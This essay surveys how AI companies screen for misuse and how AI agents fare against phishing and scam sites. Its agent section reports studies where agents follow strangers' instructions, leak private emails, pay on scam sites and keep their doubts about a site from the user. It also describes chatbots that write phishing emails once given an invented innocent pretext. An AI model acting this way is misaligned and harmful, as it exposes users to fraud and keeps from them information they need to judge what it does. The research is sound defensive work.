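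Investigators of abuse have a more urgent reason to ask whether AI made an image. If the image records real abuse, they may need to find and protect the victim. If AI generated the scene, they could spend weeks looking for someone who doesn't exist while real victims wait. But signs of AI don't rule out a real victim, because people can also use AI to alter a genuine recording. Investigators therefore need to know which parts of an image are real, and labeling the whole file "AI" or "not AI" may not be enough.

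Someone enforcing a ban on AI, like ICML's, has to know whether AI was used. That knowledge can also be decisive when an image is offered as evidence. An examiner needs to know whether the student did the work. A finding of AI authorship can show that the student didn't, but a finding of human authorship leaves open the possibility that another person did. Someone who gets a call from a person claiming to be a minister needs to confirm the caller's identity. An agency counting comments needs to know how many real people chose to send one.

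## What can AI companies look at when they screen for misuse?

An AI company that screens its own chatbot for misuse can look at what the user asks for, what the output's eventual reader would be asked to do, and how the account is used over time. Misuse classifiers, which are models that detect requests or outputs serving harmful ends, do much of this work. Testing whether AI wrote the output wouldn't help, because AI wrote everything the chatbot produces, including both honest customs notices and parcel scams.

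### The prompt, the output and the account

In Reuters' investigation *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (2025), Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described the usual order of checks. Filters first check the user's prompt. If it passes, it goes to the model, which is trained to refuse harmful requests. More filters then check the answer before the user receives it. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's classifiers are Claude models, and several can run during one conversation, each screening for a different kind of harm. Companies also ban accounts. Google, for example, lists disabling accounts as a defence against misuse of Gemini, alongside classifiers and protections inside the model.

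Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write the parcel text. The prompt may reveal facts that the finished text leaves out, such as that the user doesn't work for Royal Mail or wants to reach people over 70. The output shows what the text asks the recipient to do and any manipulation tactics it uses, so a classifier can examine it much as the recipient's filter would. But the draft has no sender yet and may have a blank where the link will go, so the AI company lacks the evidence that is often most useful to a mail filter.

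Companies can also look at the account's earlier conversations, refused requests, uploaded files and connection details. These matter most when each request looks harmless by itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who built malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the project into ordinary web-development tasks. Asking for a login page is normal, and only the rest of the project showed that this one would steal passwords.

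### What GuardPhish counts as phishing

In *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) built a test of prompt screening from 70,015 prompts, about half of them requests for phishing. They took about 42 scenarios from reports on real campaigns, covering websites, emails, text messages and phone calls, and had two AI models write the prompts. Five open models then labelled every prompt as phishing or harmless. Five security experts decided the labels for the 2,889 prompts on which the models reached no consensus.

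Under the labelling instructions, a prompt counts as phishing if it involves "creating, simulating, or assisting" an attack, or if someone could reasonably use the result to deceive people. A prompt whose intent is uncertain is labelled phishing by default. The researchers also deleted notes about "educational purposes" that the prompt-writing models had added, because these would have made classifiers more likely to label the prompts harmless.

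These rules make sense if the main worry is that users lie. But they also define a request for a staff-training email as phishing. Because GuardPhish counts blocking a security trainer as correct, it can't show how many trainers a filter would obstruct.

The models still raised plenty of false alarms, many of them on prompts about defending against phishing, such as one asking how to recognise web addresses that imitate Amazon's. Mishra and colleagues also gave 800 phishing prompts to eight open models, including the five that did the labelling, and counted how often each wrote something a criminal could use. The last column shows the range across the four channels.

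| Model | Harmless prompts labelled phishing | Phishing prompts labelled harmless | Phishing prompts that produced usable phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 5.4% | 1.0% | 35–75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.8% | 4.0% | 61.5–87.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.4% | 1.1% | 44.5–85.5% |
| Phi-3 14B | 20.7% | 0.8% | 82–91.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 2.5–33.5% |

Phi-3 labelled more than 99% of the phishing prompts correctly, yet it wrote usable phishing for most of the prompts in the second test. Mishra and colleagues call this an "enforcement gap". The instructions may explain part of the gap, since the models were told to treat doubtful prompts as phishing when labelling but not when writing. Either way, a model that can recognise phishing may still write it, which is a good reason to run a separate classifier first.

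The researchers trained five small classifiers for that job, and the best correctly labelled 98.27% of held-out prompts from the same collection. However, GPT-4o mini wrote the phishing prompts for websites, emails and texts, while Grok wrote the harmless ones. A classifier could therefore have scored well partly by recognising which AI wrote the prompt, much as the fake-news classifiers described earlier learned to recognise ChatGPT's style.

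Even if the classifier were 98.27% accurate on real users' prompts, it would produce many false alarms. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 asks for phishing, and that the classifier misjudges 1.73% of phishing requests and 1.73% of harmless prompts. Out of a million prompts, it would catch 983 of the 1,000 phishing requests and wrongly flag about 17,300 harmless prompts, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but phishing requests are surely a small minority. A flag like this justifies looking at the rest of the account but is weak grounds for a ban.

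### A phishing email for training and one for fraud

A security manager asks a chatbot for an email telling employees that a parcel is waiting, with a button marked "Arrange redelivery", to find out who clicks. A criminal asks for the same email. The model could give them both identical text, including the requested action and the false deadline. The manager's button leads to a page explaining the mistake, as part of a test the employer has approved, while the criminal's leads to a page that collects card numbers. Even an accurate output classifier cannot tell the two emails apart.

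Refusing both requests would obstruct a common security practice. The security company Proofpoint told Reuters that its clients had sent their own employees millions of test scam emails in a year, and that 5.8% of the emails had fooled someone. Granting the request whenever someone mentions training is no better, because a criminal can mention it too.

Reuters tested how much a request's stated purpose affects whether chatbots will write phishing emails, with help from Fred Heiding, the phishing researcher whose experiments appeared in earlier sections. Grok wrote a phishing email aimed at older people when a reporter asked for one. Five other leading chatbots mostly refused when the request made clear that the aim was to defraud older people, but all five wrote deceptive emails after reporters invented an innocent purpose or applied a little persuasion. Heiding then sent nine of the emails,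 from five of the chatbots, to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The reporters had picked the most convincing emails from several dozen, so that rate isn't a reliable estimate for a typical one. The chatbots are also more than a year old, and Google retrained Gemini after hearing the results.

The Reuters reporters really were investigating phishing, and nobody lost any money. A classifier that accepted such an explanation would have correctly allowed their requests, but it would also have allowed a criminal who typed the same words.

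The chatbots were also inconsistent. Grok refused one request and granted the identical request a few minutes later in a new session. If a model refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. The account's history includes the refusals, but a classifier that is given only the successful attempt can't take them into account.

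Willner called the defences "deeply imperfect", because they reject some legitimate requests and let some illegitimate ones through. He said companies have to balance the two kinds of mistake to keep their products competitive. A stricter prompt filter would block more illegitimate requests but also more legitimate ones, because it still couldn't distinguish the manager from the criminal.

An AI company could tell the manager from the criminal by checking facts outside the conversation. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in areas like advanced biology, where the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and that the safest course is to offer the most powerful capabilities only to users it has vetted. For phishing tests, a company could ask the customer to prove control of the email domain that will receive them. The manager could do that in minutes,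 but a criminal targeting strangers generally couldn't.

### What gave real operations away

When criminals use a chatbot for office work, the AI company can see evidence that their victims never see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service that defrauded Indonesian men. Many of its requests were for ordinary work, such as advertising copy, help with a website and translations between managers and staff. But one user who wanted tax advice gave "scammer" as their occupation. The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final payment.

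The same publication covers a network that posed as law firms and offered to recover money for people who had already been defrauded. Its members used ChatGPT mostly for translation and sometimes asked for a reply in the style of a lawyer, as thousands of honest people do. They also asked for fake bar association cards, which is much harder to explain innocently.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that ran romance, investment, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time. The stories varied, but the users repeatedly created false identities and forged documents, including passports and legal notices. Some also kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, which suggested forced labour. A classifier designed to detect one familiar scam script would have caught only part of this activity.

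OpenAI began that investigation after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI (2025) also credits a tip from Meta, WhatsApp's owner, for exposing a network that translated short messages between Urdu and English for a job scam. Meta could see who received the messages, while OpenAI mostly had translation requests.

Account evidence is even more important when the output asks the reader for nothing. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), users had ChatGPT write short comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, a view many Americans sincerely hold. The users wrote their prompts in Chinese, asked for posts by supposed Americans and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. This isn't conclusive, since an immigrant might use a VPN and ask for help with an English post. Work reports that the users uploaded for editing were stronger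 evidence, because they discussed how to set up credible accounts and keep social media platforms from noticing the coordination. The posts attracted little or no engagement.

The pattern may also not be visible in the conversations. Over two weeks in April 2026, an app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 dating personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people on apps that claimed to be fully human. Anthropic found that the instructions resembled those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and that the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that investigators sampled. Its instructions included a rule against admitting that it was automated, which a classifier could look for, but a companion app whose users know they are talking to an AI might have the same rule to keep up the fiction. The studio also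 used other companies' models to make pictures and suggest replies for its paid human workers, so each AI company had only part of the evidence.

A classifier's flag can also start an investigation. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about a virus. The application described the work as civilian but placed it at a military institute. That mismatch led investigators to a platform serving dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

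That case shows how much account screening depends on each account belonging to one user. The platform mixed many people's requests and sent them through a service that kept no record of their content. Another reseller described in the same publication had more than a dozen unrelated customers behind one account. Someone who runs an open model at home has no account to screen, and can leave out a prompt filter as easily as a watermark.

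### What companies publish about their mistakes

Threat reports are a poor guide to how often screening works, because companies choose which cases to publish and can't describe the ones they missed. Anthropic calls its cases notable and novel examples rather than typical misuse. The nine-in-ten refusal rate for malicious requests is useful, but it covers one group of accounts. OpenAI's description of the Cambodian network doesn't give the share of scam requests that ChatGPT answered before the ban.

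Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to the July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The January edition (2026) gives 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for the previous six months. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously.

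Neither percentage is a false positive rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many innocent accounts Anthropic banned and how many it left alone. Overturned bans were about 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026, but many people with a good case may never have appealed. The totals also cover every kind of violation, including using Claude from an unsupported country, so we can learn very little from them about the fraud classifiers.

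An outsider judging those classifiers would need to know what share of scam requests they miss and what share of harmless requests they block, with separate figures for people such as security trainers. A company could estimate both by having staff review a random sample of conversations. The staff would have to read a great many private chats, because if one conversation in 1,000 involved a scam, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten.

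## What changes when the reader is an AI agent?

The parcel text does no harm until someone acts on it. In the earlier sections, the one acting was always a person, even when a language model had filtered the message first. An AI agent is a model that can use tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. It can read the text for its user and pay the £1.45 itself, before any person has judged the message.

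A safe agent has to check whether an instruction comes from someone with the authority to give it and whether the requested action is acceptable. It can't determine either one from whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

### Who is entitled to instruct an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort her messages, and one of them is the parcel text. Unlike the user, the sender has no right to give the agent instructions. A genuine customs notice from Royal Mail gives the agent a good reason to tell the user about a £12 fee, but Royal Mail has no more right than the criminal to order the agent to pay it.

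AI companies write this distinction into their rules for models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should act on: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products with Claude, and users. Someone's status depends on their role in the conversation and "not by what kind of entity they are". When one copy of Claude directs several others, it is their principal, so its instructions count even though an AI wrote them. It should treat what they report back as information. A person on the other side of a negotiation is not a principal, despite being human. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them without obeying them.

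OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the most authority to OpenAI's own rules, then to developers' instructions and then to users'. Web pages, quoted text and tool output have no authority unless someone higher up delegates it to them, and neither do the model's own earlier messages.

An agent that used an authorship test would get many of these cases wrong. It would reject orders from a supervising agent, or from a user who drafted her prompt with a chatbot, and accept a stranger's orders because a human typed them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) shows the danger of accepting a stranger's orders. People asked agents that belonged to someone else to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of the requests, disclosed 124 email records, and refused only requests that looked overtly suspicious.

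Authority also depends on what the user has asked for. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that contains a request. The email is only data to report if the user wants a summary, but it carries an implied instruction to deal with the request if the user wants the agent to respond. OpenAI considers a harder case, in which a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on her company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. Although she has delegated authority to the page, the assistant should ask her before doing that, because a source with authority can still contain unacceptable instructions.

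Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker places instructions in outside content to make a model do something its user didn't ask for. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source and reports that this makes them more resistant to such attacks. Ranking does less against ordinary fraud, because a user who has been fooled will give her agent the scammer's instructions herself, with her own authority.

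### Acting on messages that the model distrusts

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do in that situation. They created 196 false notices and paired each with a genuine one from the same invented organisation. Of the false notices, 79 sought login details or payments, and 117 gave false information, such as wrong schedules or locations. Each of five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked the model to do what the notice called for, and the model could use simulated tools to submit a form, send a payment, share a message or add a calendar event.

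| Model | False notices acted on | Those it had rated 3 or lower | False notices acted on, with no rating step | Genuine notices acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 63% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 73% | 91% | 99% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 67% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 27% | 48% | 89% |

All five models acted on notices they had rated as doubtful, and four did so most of the time. Rating the notices first reduced harmful actions, which rose by an average of 15 percentage points without this step. A test that begins by asking for a rating therefore makes models look safer than they are in ordinary use.

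Gemini refused every request for login details or payments, but acted on 48% of the notices about matters such as schedules, which it had given an average rating of 1.7. Those actions are harder to call mistakes, because the models couldn't check whether a meeting place had really changed, and the scoring didn't distinguish acting silently from acting and warning the user. The other four models' behaviour is more worrying, because they also acted on 34% to 99% of the requests for login details or payments.

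Tests based on real scams gave similar results. Kanaan and colleagues adapted 100 scam text messages, including a delivery scam much like the parcel text. The four open models did what the scammers wanted in 79% to 97% of cases, and Gemini did so in 5%.

The *Model Spec* tells the assistant to seek confirmation before a costly action if the user may have made a mistake. Someone who requests a payment because of a false notice has made one, so the agent should check even though the user asked for the payment and it is the user's money. A low credibility rating should have been enough to prompt that check.

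The user's request did explain part of the behaviour. In another version of the test, the user only forwarded the message with the relevant details and asked the assistant to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell from about 73% of cases to 40%. For notices the models had rated 3 or lower, they fell from 67% to 27%. Gemini's rate fell from 28% to 1%. But the models also carried out fewer genuine requests, by a similar proportion, so they had become more passive but not much better at distinguishing harmful requests from genuine ones. In the 40% of cases where they still acted harmfully, only the message had specifically asked for the harmful action.

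Making the fraud more obvious hardly reduced harmful actions. The researchers added spelling mistakes, generic greetings and urgent wording to the messages but kept the requests the same. The models' ratings of the messages dropped by almost a full point on the seven-point scale, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Even when a model rated a rewritten message 1 or 2, it still acted 65% of the time. Recognising manipulation tactics therefore does little good unless it also changes what the agent does.

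A short warning about fraud at the start of the conversation reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. Gemini's rate of harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of genuine requests it carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%. It became more selective, going from about three to about seven times as likely to act on a genuine request as on a false one, but few people would keep an assistant that ignores about half of their legitimate requests.

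Gemma 2 9B acted on 87% of real attacks before training. After training on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the right action, it acted on 16% and still completed 84% of genuine requests. Without the rating step, it acted on 44% of the attacks.

### Paying on scam websites

Four of the five models in *Beyond Belief* were fairly small open ones. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, as agents that shop, book and invest for a user. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones on their own computers, and made sure that a sign of the fraud was visible on each scam site before the agent could pay or hand over details. Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna went on to pay or hand over details on 11% of the scam sites, and those using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on 35%. The agents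 completed nearly all the tasks on the legitimate sites.

When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same models recognised 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. So most of these failures didn't come from an inability to spot fraud, although being asked may have made the models more likely to spot it.

Wu and colleagues found that agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that involved a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The agents seem to have learned that sharing passwords is dangerous, but to treat paying as an ordinary part of shopping. One agent paid after reporting that a site required 200 roubles to release a 100-rouble withdrawal.

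When agents went ahead despite a concern, they usually gave the user's request as the reason (317 of 354 cases). Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. But when agents stopped and warned the user, they usually said that the request did not cover the website's terms. A user who asks for a holiday rental hasn't agreed to send a deposit to a private individual, even if the website requires one.

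In 164 of 220 cases where an agent noted a specific risk and went ahead, the concern appeared in its reasoning but in none of its messages, so the user wouldn't have known that the agent had doubts.

When one sentence was added to the user's request saying that some websites may be scams, deception fell by 24 points in the three models tested, and task completion on legitimate sites fell by only 3. That is a much better tradeoff than Gemini's in the other experiment, perhaps because these websites contained evidence the agent could find. Real scam sites may not contain such evidence, since many show nothing wrong until the goods fail to arrive.

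### How configuration changes what an email agent blocks

A business that deploys an agent also gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which describe its job and priorities. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested how much these instructions matter. Eleven models judged 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under ten sets of instructions. Each model had to decide whether to follow the link in the email, with no person checking. These are averages across the models for four of the ten:

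| Instructions | Phishing missed | Honest emails blocked | Likelihood ratio of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% | 1.6 |
| Balance safety and productivity | 30% | 30% | 2.3 |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% | 2.5 |
| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% | 1.7 |

The instructions greatly affected how much phishing some models missed. GPT-4o mini missed under 1% with one set and 97% with another. But the likelihood ratios are low throughout, so telling an agent to be careful or quick mostly changes how much email it blocks. If 1% of 10,000 emails were phishing, the security-first agents would stop 93 of the 100 phishing emails and about 5,600 of the 9,900 honest ones.

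Litvak then told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. With this instruction, GPT-4o mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked 3.8% of the honest ones, a likelihood ratio of about 25. But criminals can make the two domains match. They matched in 73 of the phishing emails, and GPT-4o mini caught only 30% of those. On average, the models caught 43% of these 73 emails with the domain instruction, compared with 81% with the minimal instructions. The domain instruction led the models to discount other problems they could notice. One model noted that a web address was unusual but decided that this "does not override domain consistency".

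The cue also failed on honest mail. People often send links to shared documents or meeting tools on another company's domain. When Litvak wrote 100 honest emails with such links, GPT-4o mini blocked 72% of them. The low figure of 3.8% came from a collection in which 98.4% of honest emails had matching domains. If 30% of a company's honest mail linked to other domains (an invented figure), the agent would block roughly 24% of all honest mail, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 25 to about 4.

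Allowing the models to block an email for other reasons, even when the domains matched, helped some much more than others. GPT-4o mini caught 77% of the difficult phishing and blocked 8% of honest emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 96% but blocked 68% of honest emails. Instructions that suit one model can make another unusable, so a business needs to test the model and instructions it plans to deploy together.

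On the ten hardest phishing emails, two of the three models still missed nine each, and the third missed seven. The models described domains as well established when they knew nothing about them. Litvak argues that an agent needs outside facts here, such as a domain's age or a list of the company's known suppliers, though the study didn't test an agent with access to them. The study also left out sender authentication, but authentication wouldn't stop a criminal writing from their own domain.

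### Limiting what outside text can set off

If models can't reliably recognise deception, or recognise it and act on it anyway, the system around them has to limit the damage. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that spotting a manipulative message is as hard as detecting a lie, and that the agent often lacks the context it needs to do so. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the employer limits the refunds the worker can give, whatever a customer says.

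An attacker needs a way to influence the agent and a harmful action the agent can take. The agent with the parcel text has both, because it reads messages from strangers and can use a payment card. Its developer could set a limit that applies however convincing the text is, either by letting the agent read the messages but not pay, or by letting it pay only companies the user has already approved.

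The *Model Spec* requires the user and the assistant to agree on such limits, including how much the assistant may spend, which tools it may use and when it must stop. But a spending limit alone wouldn't stop the parcel scam, since £1.45 is below any sensible limit and the criminals are after the card number. The limits also have to cover who receives money and what information leaves the user's control.

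An agent should ask the user before taking a consequential action. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, OpenAI has it either show the user the information and ask for confirmation, or block the transfer. The agent can avoid some questions by choosing an action that is easy to undo, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them. The *Model Spec* warns that people who have to confirm every trivial step may start approving everything.

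When an agent asks the user to approve an action, it also has to tell her what it has noticed. If it asks only "Pay the £1.45 redelivery fee?", she may say yes without much thought. It would be more useful to tell her that the website doesn't belong to Royal Mail and asks for a card number, and to ask whether she is expecting a parcel. She probably knows, and the agent may have no way of finding out.

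## Do labels saying "made with AI" protect readers?

A platform that doesn't want to block a message can label it and let the reader decide. Many platforms now label AI-generated content, and since August 2026 EU law has required such labels in some cases. In experiments, the labels make people doubt AI-generated pictures, but they also make people doubt true claims, and they do little to weaken a persuasive argument.

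### Labels about origin and labels about harm

*Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two aims a label can have. A process label tells viewers how the content was made, whatever its likely effect on them. A harm label warns that the content may mislead, whether or not AI was involved. A digital painting made with AI needs only the process label. A genuine video cut to hide its context needs only the harm label, and an AI-generated video of a riot that never happened needs both.

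A single label can't both disclose that AI made something and warn that it is harmful. A process label should be neutral, since much of the content it applies to is harmless, and it gives a platform no good reason to show a post to fewer people. A harm label should put people off, and the platform may reasonably show the post to fewer people. If readers take "AI-generated" as a warning, it unfairly damages a harmless AI painting, but if they take it as neutral, it doesn't warn them about a fake image of a riot. In both cases, the label leaves out misleading video edited without AI.

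The same researchers surveyed people in five countries, who associated "AI-generated" with content made by AI, whether or not it was misleading, and "manipulated" with misleading content, however it was made. But participants also said that both labels would make them less confident that the pictured events had happened, so even a neutral label like "AI-generated" works partly as a warning.

Process labels still have practical advantages. Platforms often find it easier to establish how a file was made than whether its message is true, and people who distrust fact-checkers may accept a neutral statement about AI. But the labels become a problem when readers treat them as a judgment of the message.

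### Misleading pictures and videos

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from late 2023 in which 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post. Every post contained an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some participants saw no label, and the others saw one of several labels.

In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "manipulated" and 0.23 for "false". These effects are small. If you picked one person at random who saw the AI label and another who saw no label, the first would be more sceptical of the claim about 54% of the time. For "manipulated", the figure is about 58%.

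The AI label also had no measurable effect on whether people said they would share or like the post, while the other three labels reduced both. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people had the largest effect on belief, at 0.34 standard deviations. All the labels had weak effects on sharing, so a platform that wants to stop a false image from spreading probably needs to do more than label it.

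Telling people that a video is fake doesn't fully cancel its effect. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence. The video still influenced people even when a warning had told them it was a deepfake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports a similar result for a video in which a witness accuses someone. The warning made people rate the video as less reliable, but only partly reduced its effect on their judgements of guilt.

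### What labels do to true claims

The 2023 experiments used only misleading posts, so they didn't test what a label does to honest content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested both true and false headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect.

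Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant AI had produced the whole story by itself, not that the story was false. A label that explained what the AI had done, such as translating a reporter's article, might therefore do less damage. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found a loss of perceived accuracy, in a nationally representative sample of British adults.

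Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, distinguished whether a claim was true from whether its image was AI-generated. They asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge news posts. A control group saw no labels, and the other participants saw labels on all or most of the AI-generated images.

| Post | Correct judgements when labels were in use |
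|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | More |
| True claim, AI-generated image | Fewer |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear difference |

The benefit in the first row was small. People correctly rejected a false claim with an AI-generated image 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't. Overall, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though that difference was barely significant. People seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim, even in a group where the researchers had put some labels on the wrong images.

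The second row depends on partly artificial posts. The researchers couldn't find enough true claims illustrated with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of misleading posts to make them true. True claims with AI images may become more common as news sites use AI for illustrations.

Labels did even worse in an experiment in China, reported in *Visible sources and invisible risks*. Lin and Zhang had 433 people rate eight health posts that ChatGPT had written in the style of the social network Weibo. A red AI label made the true posts less credible, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the false ones more credible. Lin and Zhang suggest that some readers see machines as objective. The label may also have made people less sure of their judgement of both kinds of post. The false posts had been chosen for being less credible and the true ones for being more credible, so uncertainty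 would move both ratings towards the middle. The experiment used only four posts of each kind, so neither explanation is secure.

If a phone network accurately labelled the honest customs notice as AI-generated because a clerk had used a chatbot, some recipients would probably trust the notice less, even though they would still owe the fee.

### Trust in unlabelled content

When some AI content has a label, people may assume that unlabeled content is real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each user saw 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had a label.

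Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A label lowered an image's rating by about 0.09, and seeing labels on some posts raised the ratings of unlabelled images by about 0.02. The increase was statistically significant for real photographs (0.024) but not for unlabelled AI images (0.011). Some of the extra trust was therefore warranted, but the study was too small to show how much went to AI images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

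The study in Germany also compared the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" and found no difference between them. But the small print under "Misleading" said that the post contained AI-generated media, so the study didn't compare a process label with a purely harm-based one.

The extra trust matters more when more fakes go unlabelled. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) checked Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026, just after the EU rules took effect. Experts identified 43 deepfakes among posts found by searching for risky topics, and the platforms had labelled 14 (33%). Labels can also be easy to miss, as 40% of the AI labels on Instagram weren't directly visible on the post.

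The German results allow a rough estimate of the effect of partial labelling. Suppose every labelled fake loses 0.091 points and every unlabelled one gains 0.019. If platforms label 33% of fakes, the average rating falls by 0.017 (0.33 × 0.091 − 0.67 × 0.019), about a fifth of the fall if they labelled them all. Below about 17% coverage, labelling would make fakes more believable on average. This estimate may understate the benefit of labelling, because the gain for unlabelled AI images was smaller than 0.019 and may be zero, or overstate it, because people who set out to deceive are the most likely to remove the marks that platforms look for.

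Harm labels have the same side effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, in which fact-checkers' warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them but raised belief in unlabelled headlines by about a third as much. Adding a "verified" label to headlines that had passed a check removed this side effect. A "human-made" label might do the same for AI labels, but a fraudulent text message about a parcel would qualify for it if a person had written the message.

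### Labels on persuasive arguments

An AI label is much more useful for judging whether a picture records a real event than for judging whether an argument is sound. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and they told the rest nothing.

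The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed support by 0.1 points compared with no label, and the results make a reduction of more than about two points unlikely. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. However, calling the model an "expert" may have given the message some authority, and the researchers chose topics on which few people had strong views. Older readers, however, responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

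*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label in live conversation. In the last week of July 2026, days before the EU's labelling duty began, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and not to reveal that goal. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

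| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had practically no effect, while disclosing the instructions halved the chatbot's influence. One reason may be that the label added no information, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. But that can't be the whole explanation. In the earlier experiment, only 31% of readers without a label thought an AI had written the message, and labeling it as AI-written still made no difference. Many people seem to judge an argument by its content, regardless of who wrote it.

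It isn't clear which part of the card worked. Learning that a chatbot has orders to conceal its purpose would make most people suspicious, and an honest campaign would have no such orders to disclose. Participants who saw the card also thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties against it. The experiment measured how much people's views changed but didn't test whether they became better at rejecting false claims. A similar card might also weaken a public health campaign whose facts were all correct.

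### Warnings about the request

The card is closer to a test of what content asks of the reader than a test of whether AI wrote it, because it told people what the chatbot was meant to get from them. But the card relied on the campaign to describe its own aims truthfully, which a scammer won't do. For fraud, the warning has to come from another source, such as a bank, a phone network or a filter.

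A warning shown at payment could be much more specific than an AI label. "This page asks for your card number and doesn't belong to Royal Mail" gives the reader a reason to stop before losing money. Such a warning would also appear less often. In the earlier example of a million emails, an AI label would appear on 59 honest ones for every harmful one, and people who see a label that often may stop noticing it.

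There is some evidence that people act on scam warnings. The volunteers who tried Adnan and colleagues' detector usually chose a safe action after a warning, though they had no money at stake.

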